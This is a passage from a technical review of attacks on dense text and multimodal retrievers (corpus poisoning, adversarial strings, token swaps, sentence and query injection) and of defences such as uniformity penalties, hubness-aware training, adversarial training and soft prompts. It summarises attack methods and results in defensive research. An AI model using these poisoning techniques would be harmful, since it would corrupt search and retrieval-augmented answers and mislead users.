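Calling the strings "without meaning" may be slightly too strong. When Gupta allowed only digits and symbols in the string, the share of queries for which it outranked the best relevant passage in SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, fell from 98% to 44% on E5 and from 95% to 57% on Contriever. The drop suggests that word fragments helped the strings resemble the queries.

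These main results don't test the cone hypothesis. A cone helps one document come close to many different queries, but each of these strings only had to match one. In the idealised example from the theory, a single known query corresponds to a mutual cosine of $c = 1$. The cone then makes no difference, because the planted document's threshold is 1 both with no cone and with an infinitely narrow one.

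The results limit what the table of eight retrievers shows about safety. BGE-M3 and the smallest Qwen3 were among the five models, and on every dataset except ArguAna, the strings beat the best relevant passage for 68 to 95% of queries for both models. So a model can resist passages aimed at all queries and still fail when the attacker knows the exact query.

Two of Gupta's side experiments are more relevant to the cone. One measured how random, untuned strings scored on SciFact, which gives a rough idea of how high each model scores unrelated text. The other took strings tuned on one model and tested them on another. The last column of the table averages the transfer results over five datasets and the two other models.

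| Retriever | Random string's cosine with a query | Random string's mean rank among 5,183 documents | Transferred strings that beat the best relevant passage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 0.74 | 1,482 | 12.2 |
| BGE-base | 0.58 | 2,820 | 6.5 |
| Contriever | 0.26 | 3,497 | 3.5 |

Transferred strings did best on E5 and worst on Contriever in all five datasets, which matches the order of the random strings' cosines. A likely reason is that a string needs a smaller gain in score to outrank relevant passages on E5, where the best relevant passage scored only 0.10 more than a random string, compared with 0.23 on BGE-base and 0.28 on Contriever. This fits the trend in *MemPoison*, although the query here contains no trigger. With only three models, however, the two orders would match by chance one time in six.

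The pattern also fails when the attacker tunes strings on the target model itself. These strings beat the best relevant passage for 97% of queries on E5, 91% on Contriever and 78% on BGE-base. Contriever was more vulnerable than BGE-base, even though it is the least concentrated of the three by this rough measure. Vector length can't explain this, because Gupta scored all three models by cosine similarity.

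## Training that spreads embeddings out

The best test of whether a narrow cone itself makes a retriever easier to manipulate would be to change one model's geometry, keep everything else the same and attack both versions. No published study appears to have done this with adversarial passages and a text retriever. In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues retrained a small retriever with a penalty on high cosines. The penalty didn't make the model consistently more stable against reworded queries, and they did not report a poisoning attack on the retrained model.

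### How contrastive training shapes the space

Many models divide every score by a constant $\tau$, called the temperature, before computing the contrastive loss. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, worked out what this loss rewards when all vectors have length 1 and each example comes with a very large number of wrong answers. Apart from a constant, the loss approaches

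$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,E_{x,y}\left[f(x)\cdot f(y)\right] \;+\; E_{x}\left[\log E_{x^-}\, e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\right],$$

where $f(x)$ is the vector of $x$, the pair $x, y$ belongs together and $x^-$ is a random other item. The left-hand term measures alignment and is smallest when matching items have identical vectors. The right-hand term measures uniformity and is smallest when the vectors spread evenly over the sphere. Since an evenly spread space has no cone, contrastive training should in principle remove the cone without any extra penalty.

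However, the proof assumes that both members of a pair come from the same kind of data, such as two crops of one photograph. In retrieval, one is a query and the other a document. The usual loss compares queries only with documents, so it never directly pushes two queries apart.

The loss also stays the same if all documents' scores for a query rise by the same amount. In the idealised space described earlier, a genuine document scores $r + (1-r)s$, and the $r$ cancels out of the loss. This leaves $(1-r)s/\tau$, so a cone with $r = 0.8$ has the same effect on the loss as a fivefold increase in temperature. With a low enough temperature, a model can therefore reach a low loss while its vectors stay in a narrow cone.

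Contrastive training usually spreads embeddings out. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (2026), fine-tuning on 3.3 million pairs reduced the average cosine similarity from 0.126 to 0.012. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) compares 19 models by a different measure, the share of variance in the largest dimension. Most of the contrastively trained models had well-spread embeddings, but E5-Mistral's were crowded together.

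The temperature $\tau$ controls how much harder training pushes away the wrong answers closest to the query. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, showed that the push on each wrong answer is proportional to $e^{s/\tau}$, where $s$ is its cosine with the query. A wrong answer with a cosine of 0.5 gets 17 times as strong a push as one with a cosine of 0.3 at $\tau = 0.07$, but 2.7 times as strong at $\tau = 0.2$. In their experiments on images, lower temperatures spread the embeddings more evenly but also pushed apart images of the same kind of object, a problem they call the uniformity-tolerance dilemma.

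As the temperature approaches infinity, the loss pushes every wrong answer away equally, rewarding similarity between matching items and penalizing the average similarity of non-matching ones. Wang and Liu found that models trained with this version did clearly worse on later tasks unless the penalty was restricted to the most similar wrong answers.

### Penalties on similarity

A developer can also add a penalty to the ordinary loss, most simply on $r$, the average cosine between the documents in a batch. By the centroid result, lowering $r$ also lowers the highest average cosine that one planted document can have with those documents. If queries and documents share a cone, the penalty also lowers the highest average cosine that a planted document can have with the queries, which is what an attack on all queries exploits.

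But a low average cosine doesn't guarantee an even spread. Wang and Isola point out that any distribution with a mean of zero minimises the average dot product, including one with half its vectors at one point and half at the opposite point. They propose penalising

$$\log E_{x,y}\left[e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}\right]$$

instead, where $x$ and $y$ are now two random items and $t$ is a positive constant. Only a fully uniform distribution minimises this. Because the exponential shrinks quickly with distance, the penalty falls mainly on pairs that are close together.

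Some released retrievers use a penalty of intermediate strength. *EmbeddingGemma* (2025) and its successor, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), describe models trained with a "spread-out" loss based on the average squared dot product. Squaring makes the push on a pair grow with its similarity. Minimising the loss also keeps the mean embedding small, because a large set of unit vectors in $d$ dimensions that minimises the average squared dot product has an average cosine of at most $1/d$. This explains why *EmbeddingGemma 2* found no need for a separate term for the mean. In the original model, the loss was meant to make full use of the space, keep search accurate when the vectors are compressed and speed up nearest-neighbour search. Attacks on these models would show the effect of the loss only if they were also run on versions trained without it.

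### A cosine penalty on a small retriever

Li and colleagues tested whether the link they had found between high average cosine and sensitivity to changes in a query was causal. They fine-tuned the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 embedding model on MS MARCO with a penalty on the average cosine between document embeddings added to the usual objective. They used LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

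The penalty had the same effect on FiQA, which was not the training set. The average cosine similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.139, and search quality did not change.

The researchers then measured how much search quality dropped when they altered the queries in five ways:

- misspelling a word, such as "paryt" for "party"
- swapping two words
- replacing a word with a synonym
- paraphrasing the whole query, using machine translation or a paraphrasing model
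- deleting all the common function words, so that "where does the donkey talk in the bible" becomes "donkey talk bible"

The penalty brought no consistent improvement. Li and colleagues don't give figures for each kind of change, so it isn't clear whether results improved for some kinds and got worse for others.

They conclude that average cosine is more useful for diagnosing a fragile model than as a training target. That is a reasonable conclusion for reworded queries, though it rests on one experiment on one small model. They also suggest that the penalty isn't enough to reproduce GTE's robustness, including its 0% attack success rate under poisoning. The reported test can't support the part about poisoning, because it covers only changes to queries.

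The cone hypothesis predicts the null result, because the experiment tested the order of the genuine documents. In the idealised space, the cone's width has no effect on that order, whatever the query. It affects only the rank of a planted document.

If the queries had the same average cosines as the FiQA documents, the idealised example would predict that the penalty helps against some attacks. In that example, a document planted on the cone's axis outranks genuine documents whose residual cosine with the query (their similarity apart from that axis) is below a threshold. Reducing $r$ from 0.801 to 0.139 lowers the threshold from 0.47 to 0.27 for an attack on all queries, but only from 0.64 to 0.57 for an attack on one concept whose queries' residuals have a mutual cosine of 0.3. The penalty might therefore help considerably against someone who targets every query with a few passages, but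 very little against someone who targets a single concept such as Harry Potter.

That prediction could fail because the penalty acted on documents, while attackers target queries. If the documents spread out but the queries stayed in a cone, an adversarial passage near the queries' centroid might even face less competition from other documents than before. The average cosine between queries would show whether they stayed in a cone, and a poisoning test would show whether the prediction holds. That test would not be hard to run, since Li and colleagues have already attacked the ordinary 0.6-billion-parameter model.

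Their other retraining experiment changed the model's attention, the mechanism that combines information from different tokens. In Qwen3, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. GTE uses bidirectional attention, so each representation also depends on later tokens, which might explain why GTE is fairly stable when two words swap places. Li and colleagues converted the small Qwen3 model to bidirectional attention and fine-tuned it on MS MARCO in the same way, but again found no consistent gain in robustness. They caution that such a conversion may need much more training than MS MARCO provides, so bidirectional attention remains a possible cause of GTE's stability.

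### Why a correlation might not yield a remedy

The same training choices could both spread embeddings out and make a model robust. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining on large amounts of noisy web text may help LLM-based retrievers cope with misspellings. *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* attributes the fall in average cosine mainly to training with hard negatives, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. A developer who uses more varied text and harder negatives might therefore get both benefits. In that case, a cosine penalty would spread the embeddings out without supplying the training that made the model robust.

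The penalty may also shift the whole cloud of embeddings while most documents keep the same neighbours. Its gradient for each document is nearly proportional to the centroid of the batch, so it pushes every document in almost the same direction, away from the centroid. In *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders*, fine-tuning reduced average cosine tenfold but barely changed the effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the vectors use, which went from 247.0 to 247.2.

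When an attacker targets one subject, how tightly the embeddings cluster around that subject matters more than the average cosine similarity across all embeddings. A thousand tight clusters spaced evenly around the sphere have an average cosine near zero, but each cluster is still a narrow cone, so lowering the overall average would not protect any of them.

Average cosine also doesn't measure how the network responds to small changes in text. A single typo can replace several tokens, and how far this moves the query's vector depends on the network's weights. The same applies to the optimised strings an attacker tries. The penalty doesn't cover these strings, but training on manipulated passages addresses them directly.

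### Evidence from classifiers

Research on classifiers provides some evidence that spreading embeddings more evenly can make attacks less effective. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents PURE, a module that removes the strongest direction from each text's representation. The attacks tested replace words or characters to make a classifier give the wrong label, for example by swapping synonyms in a positive film review until it is classified as negative.

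Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each token's vector. PURE finds the direction $v_1$ that accounts for the most of $X$ and subtracts it:

$$X \leftarrow X - (Xv_1)v_1^\top.$$

An attention step without trainable weights then combines the tokens into one vector. The researchers fine-tune the whole model with the module in place, without adversarial examples.

On SST2, a set of film reviews, PURE raised BERT's accuracy under the synonym attack TextFooler to 30.4%, from 6.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 92.1% to 90.9%. The next table shows the effects of the method's parts separately on SST2 and MRPC, a dataset of sentence pairs that may be paraphrases.

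| Version of BERT | SST2 accuracy under TextFooler (%) | MRPC accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| Component removal only | 10.3 | 7.8 |
| Attention step only | 16.1 | 12.4 |
| Both, with exact calculation of $v_1$ | 24.5 | 3.9 |
| Both, with randomised calculation of $v_1$ | 30.4 | 17.2 |

Removing the dominant direction helped on its own, but less than the attention step did. On MRPC, most of the gain disappeared when the researchers calculated $v_1$ exactly instead of estimating it with random numbers. They suspect the randomness makes the model's responses harder for an attacker to predict. If so, part of the improvement comes from disrupting the attacker's search rather than from spreading the embeddings more evenly.

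The benefit was also smaller on Qwen2.5, a newer generative model. Removing one component raised its accuracy under TextFooler from 5.7% to 9.1% but didn't help against two other attacks. Removing three components raised it to 13.2% and helped against all three attacks, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 93.5% to 91.2%.

PURE is only weak evidence about retrieval. It calculates a separate direction for each text, so it doesn't specifically target an axis that all documents share. The attacker's task also differs. Someone attacking a classifier must move a text across the classifier's decision boundary without changing its meaning, while someone poisoning a collection can add almost any string, as long as its embedding is close to those of many queries.

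Research on images suggests the opposite. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues, 2022) compared image classifiers with the same architecture and similar training. One kind learned from labels with a contrastive loss, while the other learned without labels, so its training pushed every image's embedding away from every other's, including those of the same kind of object. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, accuracy under a strong attack was 24.3% for the classifier trained with labels and 13.7% for the one trained without them.

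Gupta and colleagues argue that the model trained without labels is less robust because spreading individual images evenly leaves the classes poorly separated. The average distance between classes was 1.98 times the distance within them for the model trained with labels, but only 1.19 times for the one trained without them. Detecting likely members of the same class and not pushing them apart closed up to 68% of the gap in robustness.

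Retrieval has no class boundaries, but the same kind of training error occurs because many relevant documents are unlabeled and get treated as wrong answers. Pushing these documents away from the query would lower the scores an adversarial passage has to beat. A strong uniformity penalty could therefore lower both the best score an attacker can reach and the scores of genuine documents, and only a poisoning test can show which effect is larger.

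### Training against hubs

Hubness-aware training aims at unequal neighbour lists instead of average cosine. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeighborRetr*, developed a method for searching videos and images with text. It keeps a memory of about 10,000 training items and uses it to estimate each video's centrality, its average cosine with stored texts. When the training decides which of a query's neighbours to pull closer, it subtracts this centrality from the ordinary similarity score:

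$$\tilde{S}(x,y) = S(x,y) - \hat{C}(y),$$

where $x$ is the query, $y$ the video and $\hat{C}(y)$ its centrality. A video that is similar to almost every text therefore gets less credit for being similar to this one. Another part of the loss encourages the system to retrieve all videos equally often, which helps videos that searches rarely return.

On the video dataset MSR-VTT, the skewness of the neighbour counts was 3.20, compared with 5.97 for a similar model trained on an ordinary contrastive loss. Search quality did not suffer, as the correct video came first for 49.5% of queries, against 49.0% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Hubs also remained less common than with competing methods when Lin and colleagues trained the model on MSR-VTT and tested it on a different video collection.

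These hubs are all ordinary videos, whereas an attacker creates a new item after training, so the loss has never adjusted that item's neighbours. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) raises this objection to NeighborRetr and similar methods. Even if training moves genuine videos away from the centre of the queries, an attacker can still target that centre.

In Zhang and colleagues' image experiments, an adversarial hub ranked first for about 200 times as many captions as the strongest natural hub. We can therefore infer little from low skewness in the original collection about what a planted item could do. Hubness-aware training might still help if it also spread the queries out, but testing this would require planting adversarial items in the retrained model's collection.

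### The cost to ordinary search

Li and colleagues' cosine penalty left search quality on FiQA unchanged, which suggests that training can remove much of the cone in a retriever's embeddings with little loss of quality. That result covers one small model and one subject area. Stronger changes, which rearrange neighbours as well as shift the mean, may reduce quality more.

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (Ralev, Baral et al., 2026) measured how much retrieval worsens when training pushes apart texts with similar words but different meanings, such as "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The researchers fine-tuned four models on NQ, with and without such pairs as extra wrong answers, and tested them on NanoBEIR, a smaller version of the BEIR benchmark, without training on its datasets.

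| Model | nDCG@10, ordinary training | nDCG@10, with near-identical wrong answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

The extra pairs made the models better at recognising negation and reversed spatial relations, but the improvement was less clear when words changed roles. Ralev and colleagues argue that one vector can't easily group texts by topic and also separate small differences in meaning. Each model had the same training time with and without the extra pairs, so the pairs probably left less time for ordinary examples. This may be a simpler explanation for part of the loss.

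The 8 to 9% loss on the small models shows that forcing similar texts apart can damage search on unfamiliar subjects. It isn't an estimate of how much spreading embeddings out would hurt search, because this method is hard-negative training and not a uniformity penalty. But a uniformity penalty that pushes hardest on the closest pairs carries a similar risk.

The effect of temperature on search quality is also hard to predict from geometry alone. In *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025), retrieval got markedly worse when the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.4, so the low temperatures that Wang and Liu link to uniformity seem to suit search. But *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) concludes that the best degree of isotropy may depend on the task. A company that uses the same embeddings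 for search, clustering and classification would have to test performance on all three tasks after retraining.

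## Adversarial training of retrievers

Adversarial training shows a model manipulated passages while it learns and penalises the model when the manipulation raises a passage's score. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that this makes a text retriever harder to manipulate. Adding an unrelated sentence to a relevant passage raised its score about a third as often on the adversarially trained retriever as on an ordinary one. Attacks that could keep replacing words still nearly always succeeded, but they needed more replacements.

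The researchers started from an early version of E5 not yet trained on labelled search data. They trained it on four datasets, including MS MARCO and NQ, once normally and several times with added penalties. The resulting models share a starting point and training data, so comparing them avoids the main weakness of comparing finished retrievers.

### Manipulating passages during training

Tamber and colleagues tried five kinds of manipulation:

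- **Simple edits** insert, delete or swap characters, or duplicate, delete or swap words.
- **Token swaps** use HotFlip's gradients to pick a replacement token that raises the passage's score.
- **Content injection** adds an unrelated sentence to a passage, or inserts the query into an irrelevant passage.
- **Projected gradient descent (PGD)** leaves the text alone and slightly shifts the vectors that represent its tokens at the network's input.
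- **Paraphrasing** uses a language model to reword each passage, and training penalises any difference between the two versions' scores.

PGD starts from a small random shift $\delta$ and takes one step in the direction that most increases the ordinary contrastive loss $L$. It then scales the shift back if its length exceeds a limit $\epsilon$. The model learns by minimising

$$L(x) + L(x + \delta), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon,$$

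where $x$ stands for the token vectors of the query and passages. No real text needs to correspond to the shifted vectors, so PGD can cover directions that a list of typos or swaps would miss.

Simple edits, token swaps and sentence injection share a different penalty. If $d$ is a passage, $\tilde d$ its manipulated version and $s$ the model's score, training adds the squared hinge term

$$w \cdot \max\big(0,\; s(q, \tilde d) - s(q, d)\big)^2,$$

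where $w$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero when the manipulation lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. When the score rises, the penalty grows with the square of the rise, so training concentrates on the most damaging manipulations.

Suppose a passage has a cosine of 0.700 with the query, and an edit raises it to 0.702. The square of the increase is 0.000004. Tamber and colleagues used a weight of 65,536 for simple edits at medium strength, which would make the penalty 0.26. An increase to 0.704 would cost 1.05, more than the model's ordinary loss of about 0.88 on held-out data. (The example assumes that the penalty uses plain cosines, as the large weight suggests.)

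Inserting the query into an irrelevant passage calls for a more lenient rule, because a passage that contains the query's words should score somewhat higher than one that doesn't. The penalty applies only if the manipulated passage outscores the relevant one. If the relevant passage scores 0.85, an insertion that raises an irrelevant passage from 0.70 to 0.80 is not penalized, but one that raises it to 0.87 is.

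The combined method uses every kind of manipulation except paraphrasing, which had helped little. It applies PGD to every token and one other randomly chosen manipulation to each passage. Each manipulation during training is a single step, whereas the attacks in the tests could take hundreds of steps.

### More edits, same success rate

The tests used 97 MS MARCO queries for which people had graded the relevance of many passages. For each query, the attacker took three irrelevant passages and edited each one until it ranked first among all 8.8 million. The attack ran for up to 512 steps, scoring 256 edited versions at each step and keeping the best 16.

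The table compares the models trained at medium strength. The three edit columns give the average number of steps an attack needed, with a failed attack counted as 512. In the third, a language model proposed replacement words that fit the context, so the text stayed more readable. The last column gives nDCG@10, averaged over 12 datasets.

| Training | Simple edits | Token swaps | Language-model swaps | Sentence injection (%) | Query injection (%) | nDCG@10 |
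|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.7 | 16.2 | 33.9 | 31.2 | 4.31 | 57.0 |
| Simple edits | 161 | 20.3 | 38.5 | 29.5 | 3.48 | 57.4 |
| Token swaps | 66.4 | 18.4 | 35.2 | 30.2 | 3.74 | 56.8 |
| PGD | 80.2 | 17.4 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 3.99 | 58.1 |
| Injection | 63.8 | 16.0 | 33.9 | 10.2 | 1.70 | 57.0 |
| Paraphrasing | 62.0 | 16.1 | 34.1 | 29.6 | 3.88 | 57.3 |
| Combined | 163 | 24.2 | 44.0 | 10.4 | 1.28 | 57.7 |

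Token swaps succeeded in every attack on every model in the table, including the one with combined training. Attacks on that model took 24.2 swaps on average, about 50% more than the 16.2 for the ordinary model. Simple edits took 163 steps instead of 62.7, but they still succeeded 93.5% of the time.

The success rates are high because Tamber and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker a large search budget. In an appendix, they compared their usual search with a weaker one, using both to attack the ordinary model and one trained strongly against simple edits. The weaker search kept 8 versions instead of 16, tried 64 per step and stopped after 128 steps.

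| Training | Success with weaker search (%) | Success with stronger search (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2 | 99.7 |
| Simple edits, high strength | 9.3 | 78.0 |

When tested with only the weaker search, training appeared to stop nearly nine in ten of the attacks that used to work. A search that could score up to 16 times as many versions recovered most of them. The success rate depends on where the attacker has to stop, and it can't distinguish between two models once it reaches 100% for both. The number of edits can still distinguish between them, and it better reflects how much extra work the defence creates for the attacker. Token swaps need little extra work, since 24 steps of 256 candidates require about 6,200 scored passages, compared with about 4,100 for the ordinary model.

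Needing extra edits may hinder attackers more when they want the passage to carry a message, since each replaced word leaves less of the original text. That protection is also limited. In one example, 40 token swaps made a passage about trees rank first for a question about whether caffeine is a narcotic. All the swaps were in the second half of the passage, so the intact first half could have held an advertisement.

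Combined training raised average nDCG@10 from 57.0 to 57.7, with gains on eight of the 12 datasets and losses of at most one point on the other four. Nearly half of the average gain came from one dataset, Climate-FEVER, so the result is better read as an absence of harm than as a general benefit. By contrast, Ralev and colleagues' training on near-identical wrong answers made search on unfamiliar datasets worse. A higher average can also hide a large loss on one dataset, as when PGD at its highest strength raised the average to 57.3 but lowered nDCG@10 on NQ from 51.6 to 42.5.

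### Swaps and injections need separate defences

Injection is the easier attack because the attacker needs neither the model's weights nor a search. Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, tested it on five retrievers. When they put one unrelated sentence at the start of the best passage for a query, the altered copy ranked in the top five 33 to 66% of the time. An attacker could therefore copy a good passage, add an advertisement and expect many readers to see it.

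The two injection success rates for the retrained models are based on different criteria. Sentence injection counts as successful if an inserted sentence raises a relevant passage's score at all, and its success rate fell from 31.2% to 10.4% with combined training. Query injection counts as successful only if an irrelevant passage reaches first place, and its success rate fell from 4.31% to 1.28%.

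Training against token swaps and simple edits hardly helped against sentence injection. The model trained on simple edits failed only after two and a half times as many edits as the ordinary model, but inserted sentences still raised its scores 29.5% of the time. Injection training cut the success rate of sentence injection to 10.2%, but the number of token swaps needed to make the model fail barely changed, at 16.0.

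Tamber and colleagues also trained at low and high strengths and calculated the rank correlation between training strength and robustness. For training against simple edits, strength had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of simple edits needed for a successful attack and −0.28 with the success of sentence injection, where a negative value means improvement. For training against injection, the correlations were 0.07 and −0.96. Stronger training against simple edits made rerankers, which reorder a retriever's results by reading the query and each passage together, more vulnerable to inserted sentences, with a correlation of 0.32.

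The two kinds of attack probably exploit different weaknesses in the model. Token swaps and typos produce odd strings whose vectors happen to lie near the query's. Inserted text is usually ordinary language, and an inserted query matches the real one because it contains the same words. Training a model to resist odd strings therefore does not protect it against ordinary words inserted where they don't belong.

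Transfer within the first kind was better than one might expect. Training on simple edits raised the number of token swaps needed to 20.3, more than training on token swaps did at medium strength. It also helped against the language model's replacements, which no training method used. Random typos take little compute to generate and require no gradients, so training on simple edits is useful to anyone with a limited training budget.

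Combined training reduced sentence injection on rerankers from 21.1% to 0.3% and query injection from 3.08% to 0.03%. Retrievers may never reach rates that low, because they compute a passage's vector without the query and so can't check whether a repeated question is followed by an answer.

The tests also leave out a stronger form of query injection, in which the attacker repeats the query. Tamber and Lin found that a random passage with one copy of the query at the start ranked first at most 7% of the time, but with three copies it ranked first 12 to 20% of the time. The later study inserted the query at one place in each passage, so the 1.28% figure may not hold against repeated queries.

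All these attacks target one known query. Corpus poisoning, which first motivated the cone hypothesis, requires a few passages to rank high for many queries. Tamber and colleagues didn't test it, but a model that makes each passage harder to steer would probably resist it better as well.

### Cheaper adversarial documents

Training on complete adversarial documents, rather than single edits, has been too slow for most researchers. *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval* (Li, Eustratiadis et al., 2025) presents a faster way to produce such documents. The attack starts from a genuine document and looks for different text with nearly the same vector, so it needs no queries.

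It uses two additional networks. The first learns to reconstruct a document from the vectors the retriever computes for its individual tokens, and gets about 99% of tokens right. The second is a small network, trained afresh for each document, that changes those token vectors. It minimises

$$L_{\text{attack}} = L_{\text{MSE}} - \min(L_{\text{CE}}, \lambda).$$

$L_{\text{MSE}}$ is the squared distance between the original and altered vectors. $L_{\text{CE}}$ is large when the reconstructed tokens differ from the original ones. The limit $\lambda$, normally 5, stops the search from increasing this difference so far that too much similarity is lost. The first network then turns the altered vectors back into text.

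Generating an adversarial document for an MS MARCO passage took about two minutes, compared with about eight for an accelerated version of HotFlip. The researchers generated one for each of 7,000 relevant passages in the MS MARCO training data. At those speeds, generating all of them one after another takes roughly ten days instead of nearly forty. The researchers then fine-tuned a retriever called SimLM with an ordinary contrastive loss, using the adversarial documents as extra negative examples.

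The attack succeeds when the adversarial document outranks at least one relevant document. Its success rate fell on all six test datasets, by an average of 7.9% in relative terms, and average nDCG@10 rose by 0.002. On one dataset the original success rate was 98.4%, and a relative reduction of 7.9% would leave it at about 91%.

The researchers call this experiment preliminary. They don't say whether they created new adversarial documents to attack the retrained model or reused those made for the original model. Reused documents would be an easier test to pass. They also don't report results for a model fine-tuned on the same passages without the adversarial documents, so ordinary fine-tuning could account for some of the change. The experiment shows that such training is feasible, but the measured protection was small.

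A third test on a text retriever had mixed results. In *RAGuard*, Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026) used a language model to rewrite correct passages with false facts, contradictions or faulty reasoning. They trained MiniLM to score the true passage at least 0.2 above the false one, and measured the share of queries for which a false passage outranked the true one and misled the chatbot. On NQ, that share fell from 10.1% to 7.2% with 10% of the examples poisoned, but rose from 6.1% to 9.1% with 5% poisoned.

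The number of queries open to attack ranged from 33 to 190. The rates at 5% match two and three successes among 33 queries, so the apparent harm may come from a single query. The benefit at 10% is hardly more certain. On NFCorpus, a medical collection, the trained and untrained models performed about the same.

These false passages also pose a different problem from strings tuned to rank high, because better embedding geometry wouldn't reveal their errors. A passage that gives the wrong date for a battle is still about that battle, so a retriever that measures similarity of meaning should place it near the question.

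### Soft prompts for a multimodal retriever

A developer can adapt a model without changing its weights by adding a few learned vectors, called a soft prompt, to its input. *DSPrompt* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to protect retrievers whose documents are pairs of images and captions. It inserts one learned vector per layer in the first third of the image and text networks, two per layer in the middle third and four per layer in the last third. These vectors increase the number of parameters by less than 1%.

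Training alternates between attack and defence. For each query, the attacker picks a misleading caption and then adjusts an image's pixels over 20 steps to raise the pair's score with the current model. The defender updates the soft prompt by minimising

$$L = L_{q \to d} + 0.5\, L_{d \to q} + L_{\text{anchor}}.$$

The first term is a contrastive loss that includes the adversarial pairs among the wrong answers. The second reverses the roles, training the model to match each document to its own query rather than to the others in the batch. Liu and colleagues say this suppresses hubness. The anchor term is the squared distance between the old and new vectors of clean queries and documents, and it keeps ordinary search close to its original behaviour.

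The evaluation used three published attacks with different targets. The table gives the percentage of queries for which an adversarial document ranked first. The last column compares the relevance of the defended model's top three results with that of the original model's top three, measured by the original model's cosine similarities.

| Target of the attack and dataset | Original model (%) | With soft prompt (%) | Relevance kept (%) |
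|---|---|---|---|
| One class of images, Places365 | 82.3 | 6.7 | 98.8 |
| One class of images, ImageNet | 71.4 | 4.4 | 99.2 |
| All queries, WebQA | 73.0 | 0.3 | 69.5 |
| One known query, InfoSeek | 100.0 | 18.0 | 92.9 |

These reductions are far larger than those for text retrievers. Only the attack on image classes resembled the one used in training. The attack on all queries aims a shared image at the centre of the queries to create a hub, as defined in the earlier image experiments. This attack almost stopped working against the defended model, but the model's results on that dataset also kept only 70% of their original relevance.

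However, Liu and colleagues made their adversarial documents with the original attacks' procedures, apparently for the undefended model. Hubs and adversarial passages often fail when used against a different model, and adding a soft prompt in effect creates a different model. The attackers in these tests couldn't adjust their images to the defended model. An attack tuned directly on that model, with more steps than the 20 used in training, would be a much harder test. The results for Tamber and colleagues' retrievers under weak and strong searches show how much the strength of an attack can matter.

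A comparison with a soft prompt trained only on clean documents would also show how much of the protection comes from changing the model at all. In a smaller experiment, Liu and colleagues varied the position and number of the learned vectors. Every version cut the share of queries with an adversarial document in first place from 67% to between 12% and 17%, so these choices seem to matter little.

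The defence also has a running cost. Average time per query on Places365, including the chatbot's answer, rose from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds.

### Does the training change the geometry?

Neither Tamber and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report anisotropy or hubness before and after training, and the SimLM experiment doesn't measure them either. These results therefore can't show that adversarial training works by spreading embeddings out, and several details suggest it works mainly in another way.

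To put an irrelevant passage first, an attacker has to close the gap between its score and that of the best genuine passage. The number of edits needed is roughly

$$\text{edits} \approx \frac{\text{gap in score}}{\text{average gain per edit}}.$$

The rise from 16.2 to 24.2 token swaps could mean that each swap gains a third less, or that the gap the swaps must close is 50% wider. The gain per swap depends on local sensitivity, which is how far a small change in a text moves its vector. The width of the gap depends on where the model places genuine texts, and therefore on embedding geometry and search quality.

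In another appendix, Tamber and colleagues made a single edit to each passage and counted how often its score rose. Combined training made such rises less common for all the kinds of manipulation they tested, though only slightly for the language model's word swaps. This suggests that lower sensitivity explains at least part of the gain. However, the count doesn't include the size of each rise, and it provides no evidence about the gap.

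The hinge penalty has no term that rewards an even spread, and a model could in principle reduce the penalty by narrowing its cone. In the idealised space from the theory, a genuine passage scores $r + (1-r)s$, so an edit that changes $s$ changes the score by only $(1-r)$ times as much. Narrowing the cone from $r = 0.7$ to $r = 0.8$ would shrink every change in score by a third and the squared penalty by more than half, without making any ranking harder to manipulate. The ordinary contrastive loss may prevent this, because it needs clear differences between scores, but only measuring $r$ could confirm that.

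DSPrompt reports the closest thing to a geometric measurement. On Places365, its soft prompt lowered the average cosine between queries and adversarial documents from 0.68 to 0.53, while the average for the clean collection fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. The prompt therefore moved the adversarial documents away from the queries but, if the clean figure reflects typical documents, barely changed the cone around queries and documents. Liu and colleagues' two-dimensional plots of the embeddings suggest the same, but such plots distort distances and can't establish whether hubs became rarer.

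Research on CLIP's text encoder shows that robustness can improve while the geometry stays nearly fixed. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, train directly for low sensitivity. If $f_0$ is the original encoder and $f$ the new one, they minimise

$$\max_{S'} \; \|f_0(S) - f(S')\|^2,$$

where $S'$ is any version of the sentence $S$ within a small number of character edits. Whichever way an edit moves the vector, the loss pulls it back to where the original encoder put the unedited sentence. The hinge penalty, by contrast, objects only to movement towards the query.

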